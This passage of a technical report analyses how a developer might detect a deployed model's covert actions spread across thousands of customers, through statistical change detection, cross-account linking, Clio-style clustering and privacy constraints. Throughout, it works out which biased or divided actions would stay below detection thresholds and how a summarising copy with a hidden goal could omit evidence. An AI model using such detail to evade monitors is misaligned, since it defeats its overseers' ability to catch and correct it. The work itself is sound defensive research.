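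The developer could also compare each customer with its own past. The review reports that Neill and Lingwall did this for disease outbreaks. Their p-value is (1 + the number of past counts higher than today's) / (1 + the number of past counts). This method needs no assumption about how counts vary, but it needs a long history. To show that today's count is as unusual as a score of 3.5, the developer would need about 4,300 past counts, or nearly 12 years of daily records. The developer could keep the counts for longer than the text they came from, but no model stays in use for 12 years.

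A developer that finds nothing should say how large an attack it could have missed, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does for its own null results. With 10 million actions a month, a baseline rate of 1% and an alarm set at 5 standard deviations, an attack that added about 1,570 events a month would go undetected half the time. If the attack were spread evenly over all the customers, it would raise each one's rate by 0.016 percentage points. Those events could also be divided among 1,500 customers, with an average of just over one extra event each.

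### Detecting a change as it happens

A monthly total can take weeks to show an attack that began mid-month. Sequential tests update after every action or batch of actions. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its rule:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + ln(f₁/f₀))

Here f₁ is the probability of the latest observation under the attack and f₀ is its probability without the attack. If the event occurs in 1.1% of actions under the attack and 1% without it, each event adds about 0.095 to the total and each action without the event subtracts about 0.001. Over 1,000 actions, these changes add up to about −0.05 on average without an attack and +0.05 with one. The total stays near zero until an attack begins, then climbs until it reaches a threshold and raises an alarm. A Shewhart chart,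 an older method from factory quality control, checks only the latest batch and ignores the evidence from earlier ones.

With a lower threshold, CUSUM detects a change sooner but raises more false alarms. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy series rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to notice by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

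When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly |ln α|/D, where α is the false-alarm rate per observation and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount each observation adds to the total after the change. In the example with 10,000 customers, D is about 0.00005. If the developer accepts one false alarm in ten years, or one in 1.2 billion actions, the delay is about 430,000 actions, a little over a day of pooled traffic. For one customer that also accepts one false alarm in ten years, the chart would be useless, because the formula gives a delay of about 20 years, twice the time between false alarms.

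Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the false-alarm rate, going from one false alarm in ten years to one in a thousand years would add only about seven hours to it. But D shrinks roughly with the square of the effect, so an attack that adds a tenth as much takes about a hundred times as long to detect, even with a test designed for it.

CUSUM also tolerates some drift. When the developer designs it to detect a rise from 1% to 1.1%, the running total tends to fall back unless the actual rate exceeds about 1.05%, so neither a drift of 0.01 percentage points nor an attack of the same size would often cause an alarm. The changes in *What Fable Actually Chooses* are so large that almost any design would raise alarms for many tools at each release.

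If the attack reaches only some customers, the developer can run a separate CUSUM for each customer and combine them. In a comparison with ten sensors, *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found that using the largest CUSUM total detected the signal faster when it reached one or two sensors, while adding the totals was faster when it reached three or more. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (2024) applies higher criticism to changes that affect a few streams out of many. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) shows that the shortest possible delay depends on the fraction of streams affected. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of streams when that fraction is moderately small, but grows much faster, as a power of the number of streams, for the smallest fractions.

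### False alarms across thousands of patterns

A developer that doesn't know what an attack will look like has to watch many patterns. Suppose it checks pooled counts of 10,000 patterns every day and investigates any result that chance would produce once in 1,000 checks. It would have 10 false alarms a day on average, or 3,650 a year. If one real attack happened that year, investigators would have to find it among those false alarms.

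Raising the threshold from 3.1 to 5 would reduce false alarms to about one a year. The attack that reaches all 10,000 customers would score about 5.8 on an average day's traffic, so it would usually still exceed the threshold. A developer therefore does not need to suspect a particular package in advance, as long as the package's name is one of the patterns and the attack is widespread.

Checking every pattern separately for every customer means checking 100 million counts a month. If a customer normally has about 10 events, a threshold of 6 means flagging 29 or more, which would produce more than 700 false alarms a year. A bell curve would predict only about one, but counts this small don't follow a bell curve closely enough at the extremes. To get down to about one false alarm a year, the developer would have to raise the threshold to around 35 events. An attack that adds one event a month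 to a customer's count would never get near that.

A detector can limit the number of false alarms or their share of all alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that running an ordinary CUSUM on each stream controls roughly how many false alarms occur in a given period. Controlling the false discovery rate instead would assure investigators that, say, at most a tenth of alarms were false on average, but the methods the paper describes do this with thresholds that rise over time, and they cannot guarantee a finite detection delay in the worst case. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proposes a compromise family of error measures called error over patience. For a developer, a fixed monthly limit on false alarms is probably more sensible, because it matches the number of investigators available and does not make later attacks harder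 to catch.

The developer could also test the whole list of patterns at once. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) adapts higher criticism to test whether a few categories out of many differ between two tables of counts. The tables could hold every package name's total before and after an update. The test could then detect slight rises in several names' totals, even if none had risen enough to cause an alarm. However, any update that changes a model's habits across many tools would also trigger the test, and the developer would learn only that the model's behavior had changed.

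### A plan with no common rate

All of these tests look for events that happen too often, or for customers where they do. A divided plan may contain no such event. In the earlier example, the change to the package, its low risk rating and its adoption by the bank each add one event to a different count. If each kind of action normally happens 100,000 times a month, give or take 315, the plan adds 0.003 to each score. Adding more customers makes the plan harder to detect, because chance variation grows while the plan stays the same size.

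Tests for a few affected customers also fail, because only three customers out of 10,000 have an extra event, each has just one, and the events are of different kinds. Searching for the combination wouldn't help either. With 100,000 actions of each of the three kinds, there are a quadrillion ways to choose one of each, and only one of those is the plan.

The three records all contain the same package name. If the developer grouped its records by that name, it might have only a few dozen to read instead of a quadrillion combinations. But sessions share thousands of details, such as names, files, addresses and phrases, and most of these don't indicate an attack.

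## Linking events that come from different customers

Linking means deciding that events in different sessions, or at different customers, belong together. To find the divided plan, a developer would have to link its three pieces among millions of unrelated actions. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can wrongly split one attack into separate groups or merge unrelated requests into one. The paper also shows that a monitor cannot avoid both errors when nothing it observes distinguishes the attack's requests from others.

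### What the developer has to keep

For each action, the developer would want the account, the time, the model version, the tool call, any outside destination (such as a website, a package or an email recipient) and the surrounding text. The sizes below are rough estimates for the 10,000 companies in the earlier example, whose copies of the model take 10 million actions a month.

| Link | Data per action | Storage per month | Usual source of false links |
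|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, payment or network address | 100 bytes | 1 GB | Resellers and shared proxies |
| Outside target | 200 bytes | 2 GB | Popular packages, sites and recipients |
| Timing | 8 bytes | 80 MB | Office hours and scheduled jobs |
| Model version | 4 bytes | 40 MB | Every customer on the same version |
| Wording or purpose | 6,500 bytes | 65 GB | Similar work at unrelated companies |

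Disk space is not much of an obstacle. A developer with a thousand times this traffic would need about 65 terabytes a month for text, provided it avoided storing the same text repeatedly. Each request in an agent's session repeats the earlier messages. If a session has 100 actions that each add 5,000 characters, storing every request whole takes about 25 million characters, while storing only the new text takes 500,000.

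The greater problem is that the text contains customers' code, emails and sometimes passwords. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, acknowledge that their linking method would require a developer to keep and search sensitive histories, which raises problems of consent and access control. The shorter fields reveal less, but a list of the packages a company installs and the addresses it writes to still shows a lot about what it is building.

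### How well each link works

Linking sessions by owner is easy and works well when the owner is the attacker. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested a system that links sessions by user ID. A model reads the assistant's outputs in each session and marks which items from an expert-written list they contain, such as a page that captures passwords or code that sends email. The system then combines the marks from all of a user's sessions and flags the user if the marks cover enough components of a known attack. In a test with 336 scenarios, it caught 75% of attacks, compared with 45% for a detector that judged each session separately. About 95% of each system's flags were correct.

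This only works if the sessions belong to one actor. If a developer combined the marks of 10,000 honest companies, it would find nearly every component on the list, because one company is building a login page and another is writing email software. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details, devices and network addresses to link an attacker's separate accounts, but these can also link accounts that belong to unrelated people. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an account that had drafted a grant application for virus research and turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

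Timing is too weak to use alone. Ten million actions a month is nearly four a second, so each action shares its minute with about 230 others. Timing becomes more useful once another signal has reduced the number of actions to compare. Without any bias, the 10,000 companies would choose the obscure package about 200 times a month, and two of those choices would fall within a minute of each other by chance only about once a month. Ten within a minute would be worth investigating. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) likewise recommends using its method of linking accounts by timing only after other detectors have raised an alarm.

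All customers using a model version have that version in common, so the developer cannot use it to tell which of their actions belong together. It is mainly useful for comparing versions.

A shared target is more informative if it is rare. A package name that appears in three sessions connects three pairs of sessions, while one that appears in 2,000 connects almost 2 million pairs. Matching names is easy, but it only works if the name is in the text. The name may not be there if the model asks the customer's program to update all dependencies.

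Matching prompts by wording catches copies of the same prompt but misses different pieces of one project. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone planning a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They trained a small model to match questions by purpose and tested it on 2,005 questions, each of which had related questions hidden among 50,000 real user queries. The closest match was correct for 95.7% of the questions, but accuracy fell to 77.2% when they added five similar but unrelated questions for each one. In the hardest version of the test, the methods they compared found a correct match for 51% to 62% of questions from harmful plans and 88% to 96% of questions from harmless ones.

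Even these figures overstate how well the method would search ordinary traffic, because every test question had a true partner and most real requests are not part of any divided plan. A system that always returns the closest match would falsely link each of these requests to another, so a usable system also needs a rule for when to return nothing.

### What linking has achieved against people

The espionage group GTG-1002 ran the best-known attack split into innocent-looking subtasks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, a handful of which the group broke into. Anthropic found the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, though Anderson treats the case as a failure of monitoring. At its peak, the group's system made several requests a second. After detecting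 the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It does not disclose how many accounts there were, what linked them, or when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran undetected.

GTG-1002's techniques alone would not have made it stand out. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. The median actor used 16 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack methods. GTG-1002 used 30, but dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the danger to how the group chained its techniques together. But they summarised each account's activity separately, so their data are little help in judging how well Anthropic can detect coordination between accounts.

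The largest cases involve distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic linked the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases through reports from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted, but it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running.

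The September report gives the periods over which Anthropic counted exchanges in later campaigns, but the campaigns may have run for longer.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
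| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

Many of these accounts belonged to proxy services, which pass other people's requests through their own accounts. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who treated each pool of accounts as one actor would have mistaken three companies for one. In February, Anthropic described a proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

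The September report also covers GTG-10007, an espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators against roughly 50 organisations. In separate lines of work, the operators broke into networks, looked for flaws in security products, scouted foreign governments, wrote malware and collected intelligence. These lines of work shared tools and infrastructure, and the operators kept campaign records that carried information from one session to the next. Anthropic does not disclose how many accounts were involved, how long the operation ran or which shared feature first connected the work. The report as a whole covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

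In another case, a French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites that looked independent. Shared hosting let investigators trace the sites to a single operator account. The developer only needed to connect one account to many outside sites, not to link several accounts to each other.

GTG-15001 was a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps with AI personas posing as people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people. According to Anthropic, the deception was not visible in any single exchange, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. In that respect, this case is the most like a spread attack. Anthropic does not disclose what exposed the operation, but the studio reached Claude largely through proxy networks, which Anthropic often disrupts through general checks for account abuse.

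These cases are good evidence that a developer can link thousands of accounts, but they don't show how reliably it can do so. None of the reports on these cases includes the number of honest customers Anthropic linked by mistake, and Anthropic cannot count the campaigns it missed. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate as a key measure, because a company can practically stop or investigate only a small fraction of harmless traffic. Anthropic has not published this figure for its tools that detect coordinated accounts.

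### Why one model's actions are harder to link

In a spread attack, the accounts belong to unrelated honest companies that pay their own bills and use their own networks, so most of the evidence that exposed the distillation campaigns would be missing. The developer would have only the content, targets, timing and model version to link events.

The nearest human parallel is the use of stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's programs to the developer. The September report describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against 42 organisations using only stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, used one company's stolen key for about three weeks. In both cases, the account details pointed to an honest customer. Anthropic still found the activity, which is encouraging, but does not explain how. The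 parallel is imperfect because the hackers used the keys to run their own sessions against their own targets. In a spread attack, the harmful action would occur inside a session the customer started for an ordinary purpose.

In this case, the customer's request is innocent and the model departs from it in its reply or tool call, so the developer should compare the model's outputs. Liao and colleagues match users' questions, so their method would group companies that wanted similar things. Isak and Dressman's system is a better starting point because it reads the model's outputs.

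A human campaign also leaves more evidence in each account than a repeated bias does. At its peak, Alibaba's operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account, while the package bias adds about one choice per company every five or six months. People who run a campaign over many sessions need to remind the model of their targets and progress, as GTG-1002 and GTG-10007 did with saved notes. Those notes can connect the sessions, but a repeated bias works without them because every copy of the model already has it.

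*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) provides the best evidence that a developer can detect distributed attacks without knowing who owns the accounts. Its monitor used only the content of queries, pooled across all accounts in a log of real chat traffic. It caught distillation campaigns that resembled a training dataset in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms, even though each account was no busier than an ordinary user's. Monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught essentially none. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) also ignores account boundaries and compares batches of mixed traffic with harmless past traffic. Anthropic has likewise found a spam network by using a tool called Clio to group conversations by content.

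However, the pooled monitor detects any coordinated change of topic, whatever its cause. A customer that tests a model from ten accounts looks like a distiller, and ordinary coordination among users doubled between two periods of the same log. An attack spread across customers would not change the topics, because customers would keep asking for the same things. To detect it, the developer would have to apply the method to the model's actions, where the package bias affects about 1% of one kind of task. That might work for a repeated bias, but the test on queries is only indirect evidence that it would.

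Evidence about a model's own covert actions is scarcer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites a 2026 experiment in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that were simply given more history missed it, and only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. This suggests that to catch an attack spread across customers, a developer would need to keep a running record for each target as well as a large archive, because no single customer's record would accumulate enough signs.

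The consequences of a link also differ. A developer that links accounts to a human ring can ban them, but a false link may cut off an honest customer. In a spread attack, the linked accounts belong to the victims, so banning them would be pointless. A false link here would waste investigators' time and expose an uninvolved company's records to them.

### The package, the plan and the volunteer

To detect the repeated bias, the developer only needs to group the model's choices by package name and see that one package is chosen too often. Account details still help rule out other explanations. If most of those choices came through one reseller that gave the model the same instructions every time, the instructions would be a more likely cause than the model. The model would be the most likely cause if the choices came from thousands of companies with nothing in common.

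The divided plan is much harder to find, even though its three pieces share a name. Suppose that in a month's sessions, 500,000 rare details such as names, addresses and phrases each appear at three or more companies. The developer could have a model read each group of sessions that share a detail. If the model wrongly flagged 1 group in 1,000, investigators would receive 500 false alarms a month. They could limit the search to groups in which one company changed a package, another rated it and a third installed it. But ordinary packages also go through those steps, and a fixed pattern finds only plans that someone has already thought of. Isak and Dressman acknowledge this weakness in their list of attacks.

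Someone therefore has to judge whether the pieces make sense together. A reviewer who sees the code change next to the "low risk" rating can ask whether the change deserved it. The software company and the security firm each see only their own part, so neither would have reason to ask. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent separately failed to catch divided tasks. The reviewer also needs the first record to still exist when the last piece appears, which may be months later.

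The messages to the volunteer are easier to connect because they all have the same recipient. The developer could count how many customers' copies write to each address and look for sudden increases. If 1,000 companies' copies wrote in one month to someone who normally heard from five, the increase would be obvious, and similar requests in the messages would strengthen the link. A faulty release could innocently produce the same pattern, because many companies would ask for the same repair in the same week. To tell the two apart, the developer would have to check whether users had asked the model to contact the volunteer. This would require the text of at least some of the sessions, since the recipient's address and the time of the message don't show what users asked for.

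## Grouping millions of conversations without people reading them

Staff could not read millions of sessions, and few customers would want them to. Anthropic instead uses Clio, a tool it introduced in December 2024 and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Claude reads the conversations, and people see only descriptions of groups of similar ones. Clio can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. However, the original version would probably miss the package bias, because it grouped conversations by what users asked for and left out names.

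### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process, which starts with a random sample of conversations:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Each answer is at most two sentences long and must leave out all proper nouns. Ordinary software computes simpler attributes, such as the number of turns.
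2. Another model converts each summary into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. A standard method called k-means sorts the vectors into k clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, to see what sets the cluster apart.
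5. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy by proposing broader categories and assigning each cluster to the one that fits best.
6. Before anyone sees the results, Clio drops clusters that are too small, and Claude removes any whose description could identify a person or a small organisation.

A cluster must include a minimum number of accounts as well as conversations, so one busy account cannot form a cluster by itself. Anthropic publishes neither minimum. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from this kind of system, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep. Anthropic also keeps k secret, because knowing it would help people work out how much coordinated activity could escape notice. That is sensible, but outsiders therefore cannot calculate the smallest attack that Clio would show.

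Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, analysing the 10 million actions from the 10,000 companies each month would cost about $4,900, although agents' records are often much longer than the short chats used for the estimate.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, divided among 20 known categories. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it got 84% right.

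Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations about several topics left some topics out. A summary of an agent's session could easily omit the one action in a hundred that installs a package. In another check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster. Such errors hardly matter for estimating how many people use Claude for coding, but they could hide the package bias, which changes the model's choice in only 0.9% of the relevant tasks.

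The 2024 tests measured how well Clio identifies topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the accuracy figures do not apply to questions about the model's own behaviour, which the tests did not cover.

A model rated the privacy of text from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (could identify nobody). In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% scored 1 or 2 before Claude summarised them and about 1.5% did afterwards. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. These results are good evidence that Clio reveals little in ordinary use, but they don't guarantee it. *Urania* (2025) points out that Clio's protection depends on the model and is hard to express formally, and *CanaryBench* (2026) offers a way to test cluster summaries for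 leaks.

In 2026, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from clusters it was about to publish. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases. Both changes would make the published clusters less useful for finding an attack spread across many deployments, because someone looking for the biased package would need clues that point to a specific project.

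### Tracing a cluster back to accounts

Anthropic runs Clio in two versions. In the research version, its employees cannot open the conversations behind a cluster or find out whose they were. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that staff can link the safety version's results to individual accounts. According to Tamkin and colleagues, this version has no minimum cluster size and skips the final privacy check, and only a few authorised staff can see its results. If a cluster looks suspicious, they can review the accounts behind it. Anthropic does not take automated action against accounts based on clusters alone.

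The safety version is best known for finding a spam network, which Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) dates to late September 2024. Clio showed a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Investigators examined the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated, and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues add that simple text matching would have missed several abuses that Clio found.

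However, this was misuse in which the accounts all made the same unusual request, and Clio groups conversations by request. The users in an attack spread across many deployments would have no such request in common.

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for harms it had not anticipated. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, then clustered conversations in which Claude did so. A developer could do the same after every release for sessions in which the model installs packages or writes to strangers.

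### From conversations to agents' actions

Anthropic's first published results covered only consumers. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025) used Clio to sort their conversations into a fixed list of occupational tasks, instead of letting the clusters form freely. In September 2025, Anthropic added business customers who use its API, which lets customers' own programs send requests to the model.

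The study most relevant to attacks spread across customers is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which grouped actions instead of conversations. Its researchers took 998,481 random tool calls from the API, had Claude rate each one from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, and clustered similar actions. Most were low-risk. One of the riskiest clusters, with average scores of 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, consisted of backdoors for stealing API keys, disguised as ordinary development work. A scheming model's work might look like this. Anthropic believes that many such actions were security tests, but it could not tell simulated actions from real ones.

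Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. Claude could judge an action using the history included in the request, but the researchers could not follow what the agent did next.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it is the company's own product. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 of these sessions. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as what code to write. Choosing a package is usually a decision about how to do something, so users mostly leave it to the model.

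Anthropic (2026) now samples conversations every day for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Tax questions, for instance, were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May. A developer needs records like these to avoid mistaking a seasonal surge for an attack.

Anthropic has also let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR each design a study of about 250,000 conversations, in a pilot it reported in August (Anthropic, 2026). METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a model release, which allows the comparison a developer would need to find a new bias.

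In an earlier, smaller study at OpenAI, Eloundou and colleagues (2024) identified 66 common uses from 10,000 ChatGPT conversations and studied how social biases appeared in them, according to Tamkin and colleagues. The study concerned a chatbot's answers, not agents' actions in business customers' systems.

Anthropic's datasets leave out different customers:

| Analysis | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
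| Tamkin and colleagues, research version | Free and Pro users of Claude.ai | Team, Enterprise and API customers |
| Tamkin and colleagues, safety version | Claude.ai and part of the API traffic sent directly to Anthropic | Some accounts, including organisations with zero data retention |
| Anthropic, tool calls | Anthropic's public API | Clusters with too few customers or tool calls |
| Anthropic, coding decisions | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Non-interactive Claude Code use |
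| Anthropic, Economic Index of June 2026 | Chat, Cowork (an agent for office work), Claude Code and direct API traffic | API traffic that does not go directly through Anthropic |
| Anthropic, outside researchers | Free, Pro and Max users | Team, Enterprise and API customers |

Companies that use Claude through a service such as Amazon Bedrock therefore seem to be missing from all of these analyses. Omitting non-interactive coding also matters, because Anthropic says it is a substantial share of activity and because people are less likely to be watching while the model works.

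### Why a spread attack might not form a cluster

The biased model picks the obscure package in about 2,000 of the companies' 200,000 configuration tasks a month. Clio's summaries of all 200,000 tasks would describe nearly the same request and omit the package's name, so the clusters would look the same with or without the bias.

Keeping the names would not be enough. Only 1 summary in 100 would contain this name, so if a model described a cluster from 50 random summaries, the name would appear in them at least once about 40% of the time. Even then, the model would be unlikely to mention a detail from one summary when describing the whole cluster.

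Changes in a cluster's size are not much help either. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster that has grown since last month may have grown by chance. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories.

If each package had its own category, the bias would show, but a minimum category size could hide the baseline. Suppose the developer samples a tenth of the traffic and drops any category with fewer than 50 cases. Without the bias, the package would appear in the sample about 20 times a month, so the developer would drop its category. With the bias, it would appear about 200 times, as a new category with no earlier count for comparison. The safety version would have kept the earlier count of 20.

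A repeated bias is still easy to find in a sample of a tenth of the traffic, because 200 cases where 20 were expected gives a score of about 40. But the sample would almost always miss at least one piece of a plan divided into three, since the chance of including all three is 1 in 1,000. Even if it included them all, Clio would probably put them in separate clusters about software maintenance, security ratings and payment systems. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour.

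### Counting what the model chose

To detect attacks spread across many customers, it is better to extract the model's choices than the users' requests. An ordinary program could count the package names in the model's structured requests, which would take less compute than having a model read every session.

A model could then answer questions that a simple program cannot, such as whether the user had asked for the package. If a popular tutorial led 1,800 users to request the package by name in one month, the total would rise as much as it does under the bias. But a classifier like the one in Anthropic's coding study would attribute those choices to the users.

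This still requires the developer to know which kinds of choice to extract. To find other kinds, it could cluster descriptions of what the model did beyond its instructions, such as "added a dependency the user did not mention". Anthropic's tool-call study shows that a developer can group actions from thousands of customers, but it doesn't show that the groups would reveal a slight bias.

A badly worded question can produce misleading results, which are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic found that when a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude finds one, however minor. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". In the pilot with outside researchers, some questions that worked on a public set of chats gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford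 question because it strongly suspected that the wording was at fault.

Even a well-worded question that wrongly flagged 1% of actions would produce 100,000 false flags a month among the 10,000 companies. If that error rate stayed constant, the developer could treat the false flags as part of the baseline and look for increases in the total. But the rate would probably change whenever the developer switched to a new model for the analysis, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to keep moving Clio to its latest models. The developer could measure the change by running the old and new models on the same stored sessions.

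### When a model analyses its own copies

Clio uses Claude to analyse Claude's conversations. If the model had a hidden goal, the copy that summarised a session would have the same goal and could leave out an action that served it. In the research version, nobody would compare the summary with the conversation, so the omission could go unnoticed.

Clio's results show that the analysing model's habits can distort its answers even when it has no hidden goal. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop from 94% to 84% on harmful subjects to Claude's evasiveness. Anthropic's more recent guidance describes the opposite problem, in which Claude exaggerates, for example by calling mere agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". In the tool-call study, Claude sometimes reported that a person was involved when nobody was. That error is the most worrying for detecting attacks spread across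 deployments, because it could attribute the model's own actions to a person.

The model could also miss the package bias without any deception. If it considers the obscure package a sensible choice when it writes code, it may well do the same when it reviews the code.

The obvious remedy is to use a different model as the analyst. An older model from the same developer might not be different enough, since two Claude models chose the same tool 80% of the time in the benchmark of coding habits. A rival's model would be more independent, but using it would mean sending customers' records to another company. The developer could avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. Such a model may be less capable, but telling whether a user asked for a package doesn't require the best model available.

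Using two analysts would be better still. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's ratings of how concerning each cluster was with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's existing safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed revealed mistakes, such as the classifiers often missing sexually explicit material in translations. A developer could similarly have the suspect model and an unrelated one each list actions that users had not requested, then investigate the clusters where the suspect model listed fewer.

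The developer could also plant artificial sessions that contain a known biased choice. If the analysing model omitted such choices a tenth of the time, 29 planted sessions would give a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. This would test only for omissions the developer had thought of. To find others, authorised staff would have to compare real sessions with their summaries, as Anthropic's reviewers did in 2024. A random sample would need to be large, because only about 1 in 5,000 of the companies' actions involves the obscure package, and a sample of 200 actions would probably include none.

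## Mathematical privacy guarantees and their cost to detection

Clio protects privacy informally, with instructions to models and rules about cluster size. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much a published result can reveal about any one contributor, usually by adding random noise. The noise hardly affects the detection of an attack that reaches thousands of customers, but it can hide an attack on a few dozen. It also prevents the developer from reliably telling which customers an attack has reached.

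### How summaries leak

*CanaryBench*, published by Deep Mehta of Adobe in January 2026, tests whether summaries of conversation clusters repeat private details. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and gave each a 60% chance of containing canaries, which are planted strings such as an invented email address or phone number. K-means sorted the conversations into 54 clusters, and a program summarised each cluster by quoting representative conversations. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 (96%) had at least one in their summary. Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked, because each summary quoted little text.

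Mehta then dropped clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and removed any text that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. No canaries leaked, but only 32 clusters remained. The test favoured these defences, because the filter was designed to match the canaries' format and Mehta counted only exact matches. Mehta also didn't test the two defences separately. The 96% figure doesn't apply to Clio, which writes its own descriptions instead of quoting. For detection, the loss of 22 clusters matters more, because an attack on a few customers would probably form a small cluster.

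Summary statistics can also reveal information about a single conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if Anthropic withholds the figure for high frustration, a reader can work out that one conversation showed it.

*CLIOPATRA* reports an attack on the researchers' own copy of Clio. The attacker knew an invented patient's age, gender and five symptoms, planted conversations in the data and read the resulting summaries. With Claude models, the attack revealed the patient's disease in 26% of cases when the data held 1,000 conversations and in 2% when it held 100,000. It never named a wrong disease. Across four families of models, Clio's automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that revealed a disease.

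Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because the planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling from very heavy traffic and then pass human review. The researchers reply that malicious users already send Claude millions of conversations. Anthropic is probably right about most attackers, and the attack depends on published summaries, which internal monitoring does not require. But Clio cannot give customers a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

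### What differential privacy guarantees

Let D be a set of records and D′ the same set with one contributor's records added or removed. An analysis M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

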